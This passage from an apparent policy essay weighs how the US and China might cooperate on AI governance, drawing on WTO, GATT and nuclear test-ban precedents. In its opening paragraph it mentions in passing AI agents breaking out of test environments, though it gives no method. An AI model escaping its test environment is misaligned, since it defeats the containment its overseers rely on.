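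The panel could also help smaller groups. For instance, if its experts agreed on how often AI agents break out of test environments, American and Chinese officials could argue about the response without also arguing about the facts. But the panel cannot make up for the strongest AI power's absence from any agreement. Trump said in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

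### Counting signatures

Pax Silica and WAICO had 64 signatories between them by November 2026, counting Kazakhstan, which signed both, once. None of these signatures required the United States and China to agree on anything. If each group added ten members next year, journalists would report rapid growth in AI cooperation, even though the division might have deepened.

Trade offers a precedent for cooperation growing among smaller groups while stalling globally. WTO members opened a new round of worldwide talks in 2001 and never completed it, while the number of regional agreements in force passed 350.

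A better measure for AI is the number of commitments that change what states on both sides do. An incident channel would count once officials had used it to report a real case. A testing exchange would count if an American and a Chinese institute ran the same test and compared results. In late November there were almost no such commitments, although both governments could build on the September agreement.

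### The case for starting small

A few friendly governments can work out rules that rivals could not design together. In the first joint test of a model, the three institutes could find the cause of the gap in their scores by reading one another's code. Rivals might have suspected cheating. A small group can make such mistakes in private, correct them and later offer rivals a system that works. It can also start now, whereas one reluctant power could hold up a larger group for years.

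This case assumes that the founders have time. The GATT took 54 years to bring in China, and the Montreal Protocol took 22 to bring in every country, but open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only months. The case also assumes that the founders will eventually share their privileges, which Limão's evidence from the United States gives some reason to doubt. Finally, it assumes that the rival wants what the founders offer. When the United States allowed sales of the H200 chip to China, Beijing restricted purchases by Chinese buyers, so access to American chips may no longer be enough to attract China.

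### The case for starting with both rivals

The best argument for starting with the rivals comes from nuclear arms control. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to agree to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. About a hundred other states soon signed. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and almost every country eventually joined. Once the two strongest powers agreed, other states had little to gain by playing one off against the other. A US–China agreement on AI could have the same effect on states that now collect offers from both sides.

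An AI agreement between two rival governments would require both to fear the same outcome more than they fear each other's progress. Each would also have to control its own companies and be able to check on the other. The 1963 test ban treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, which the powers could detect from thousands of kilometres away. It left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. A training run is more like an underground test, since it is hard to detect from a distance. Other states might not follow, either. China and France refused to sign the 1963 treaty, and China tested its first bomb the next year.

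Governments may not have to choose between the two approaches. The Soviet Union was one of the seven founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, even though the United States and its allies used CoCom throughout the Cold War to keep advanced machines from the Soviets. Washington and Moscow could cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons because both already had large arsenals and neither wanted new competitors. The United States and China have a similar interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. But they are still racing to build the most capable models, and Chinese companies publish some of those models for anyone to download.
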